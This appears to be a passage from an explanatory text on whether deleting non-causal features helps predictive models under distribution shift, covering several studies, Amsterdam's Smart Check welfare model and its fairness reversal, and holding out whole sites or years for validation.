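Their set-up also shows how much the effects of non-causal features must change before deleting them reduces error. Suppose these features are uncorrelated with the cause and account for an amount B of the outcome's variance in training, and that their effects are s times as large in the new place. With plenty of training data, keeping them adds an error of (1 − s)² × B and deleting them adds s² × B, so deletion gives the lower error when s is below 1/2.

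| Effect in the new place (s) | Added error if kept | Added error if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 | B |
| 0.75 | 0.06B | 0.56B |
| 0.5 | 0.25B | 0.25B |
| 0 (no effect) | B | 0 |
| −1 (reversed) | 4B | B |

Keeping the features is better whenever more than half of their effect remains after the move. A feature can therefore be quite unstable and still worth keeping, which may be why deletion rarely helped on real tabular datasets. The last row shows the hospital example, in which the effect of the blood test reversed.

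*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the features and the outcome. For instance, state economic policy may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. If that policy differs between states, even the link between income and food stamps will change. A non-causal feature can help because it is a proxy for the hidden factor, so removing it removes the model's only information about what has changed.

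They compared the same three sets of features on eight of the tables. The figures below are average accuracies, in per cent.

| Features | Boosted trees, familiar domain | Boosted trees, new domain | Neural network, familiar domain | Neural network, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 69.7 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | 81.9 | 73.8 |
| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

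Most of the drop in performance in new domains came from reducing the arguably causal set to the causal one. Reducing the full set to the arguably causal one lowered boosted trees' performance in the new domain by only 0.3 points, and the neural network gained 0.5. Deleting features that have no plausible effect on the outcome seems nearly harmless, but deleting those with an uncertain role reduces performance much more.

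The evidence for hidden confounding is indirect. Reddy and colleagues found that the features, the outcomes and the links between them all differed across domains. Hidden confounding would produce these differences, but other changes could too.

Newer methods use causal reasoning less strictly. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) scores each set of features by its average error across several environments and by how much that error varies, and reports better predictions in new environments than competing methods. It selects for measured stability and doesn't need an expert to label the causes. *CAFE* (2026) uses estimated causal structure to build new features from existing ones. On US census data, its models kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A competing method that built features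 from correlations alone did worse than the raw columns in two of the three moves. These results support using causal knowledge as a guide, but CAFE adds columns, so they are weak evidence about removing them.

### A simulation in which deletion helped

Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated an observational study of lung cancer designed to favour the causal model. The features were smoking, diet and lung volume. People's financial constraints, which the data did not record, affected both smoking and diet. The full model used all three features, and the causally constrained model used only smoking and diet.

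Suppose smoking and lung cancer each reduce lung volume. Lung volume is then a collider, a feature that two other variables both affect. Among people with the same low lung volume, smoking explains the smokers' low readings, so cancer looks less likely for them than for non-smokers. A model that includes lung volume therefore learns a distorted effect for smoking. This distortion does not harm predictions as long as the relationships between the variables stay the same, because the model combines them correctly for that population.

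Pichler and Hartig then applied the models to a simulated randomised trial. Its participants received financial support and treatment for lung volume, so neither factor followed its usual pattern. The full model had been slightly more accurate on new people from the observational study, but the causally constrained model was more accurate in the trial. In the earlier two-predictor example, a model also failed once the correlation it relied on weakened.

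This result is the opposite of Nastl and Hardt's for several reasons. Pichler and Hartig wrote the simulation, so they knew the causes and could be sure that smoking and diet predicted cancer well. They also designed the trial to break the link between lung volume and the other variables, whereas moving between states or patient groups usually only weakens such links. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, the causal features predicted better only after a strong shift.

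Nastl and Hardt also suggest why ordinary moves to a new place do little damage to a model's predictions. If the new place has the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same risk, the best prediction for each kind is unchanged. Removing features is therefore most likely to help when someone intervenes in the system, for example by changing a treatment, a policy or the way staff record data. They point to research on two such cases, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical software.

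### Fairness after a shift: Amsterdam's welfare model

Gaps between groups can also change when a model is used on new data. Amsterdam's city government spent several years building Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, so it is a real burden for an applicant who is wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes tests that the investigative newsroom designed and the city ran on its own data.

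The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that included an applicant's total assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. They excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished a joint investigation with Lighthouse.

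The city defined fairness as an equal false-positive share, meaning the model should wrongly flag the same percentage of applicants in each group. It first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Although nationality was not an input, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones.

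The developers then reweighted the training data. Applicants with non-Western nationalities counted for less if their application had warranted investigation and for more if it had not, and the reverse applied to applicants with Western nationalities. Nationality was therefore used in training but was not a feature of the model. After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often. The City of Amsterdam wrote in the government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

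From June to August 2023 the city used the model on live applications, nearly 1,600 in all.

| Stage | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Human caseworkers, before the model | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model | People without Dutch citizenship (by 30%), non-Western nationals (almost double), men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Men; the nationality gap had almost disappeared |
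| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals, applicants with children |

The pilot model also flagged more people than the city intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023 and went back to its caseworkers, although its analysis had found bias in their decisions.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports blames part of the poor performance on the threshold. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the population, so a threshold that suited the training data flagged too many people in practice. Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the groups that were wrongly flagged had changed.

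The fairness measure depends on the population. A group's false-positive share is its false-positive rate multiplied by the share of its applications that are sound. In the original model's figures, about 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applicants had sound applications. If reweighting gave both groups a false-positive share of 15%, their false-positive rates would be about 37% and 28%. If 80% of applications in both groups were sound in live use, a model with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 30% of non-Dutch applicants and 23% of Dutch ones, so the shares would no longer be equal. The gap in the pilot ran in the opposite direction, so something else must also have changed, and chance may have played a part in such a small sample.

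Reweighting also widened the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants during development. The city told reporters in a statement that it did not check for parenthood.

### Holding out whole sites or years

An analyst can estimate how a deletion will affect transfer by leaving out entire sites, one at a time:

1. Choose the full set of features and the reduced sets to compare. Use the site code for splitting the data but not as a feature.
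2. Set one site aside. If anyone has records at several sites, remove that person's records from the training data too.
3. Train each model on the other sites. Choose settings by holding out sites within that training data, so that the choice also favours models that transfer.
4. Test every model on the site set aside, both overall and for each group.
5. Repeat for every site and compare the models site by site.

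To test performance in later years, the analyst trains on data up to a certain year, tests on the next one and then moves the cut-off forward. Years should stay in order, because training on 2024 and testing on 2022 would be leakage.

An average across held-out hospitals can hide large differences between them. Suppose there are five hospitals of equal size, four like hospital A in the blood-test example and one like hospital B. When the analyst holds out one of the four, the training data come from three hospitals like A and one like B, and the model with the test column is off by 5 points for every patient. When the analyst holds out the fifth, that model is off by 20 points. The model without the column is off by 10 points at every hospital. The average squared error is 100 for both models, even though including the column halves the error at four hospitals and doubles it at the fifth.

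Finding out why the fifth hospital differs is then more useful than deleting the column everywhere. The analyst can fit the model separately at each site and compare the feature's effect. If the effect keeps more than half its strength at nearly every site, the table above supports keeping the feature. If the effect changes sign between sites, the analyst should ask staff how they record the feature, and perhaps replace it with something that means the same thing at every site, such as the test's result.

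The number of sites limits this check, since five hospitals give five comparisons however many patients each one has. The check also covers only the kinds of change already present among those sites. In the example from Kostin and colleagues, comparing two training sites that differed in one cause did not reveal that a symptom would shift in the new population.

A few cases with known outcomes from the new site can help to choose between models. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed to choose reliably between two models is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the difference in their errors there. In their example, the errors of the full model and the one with the stable symptom differ by only 0.06 after a shift of 1, and by 0.83 after a shift of 3. Choosing correctly takes about 15 times as many cases after the smaller shift, but a wrong choice there adds much less error.
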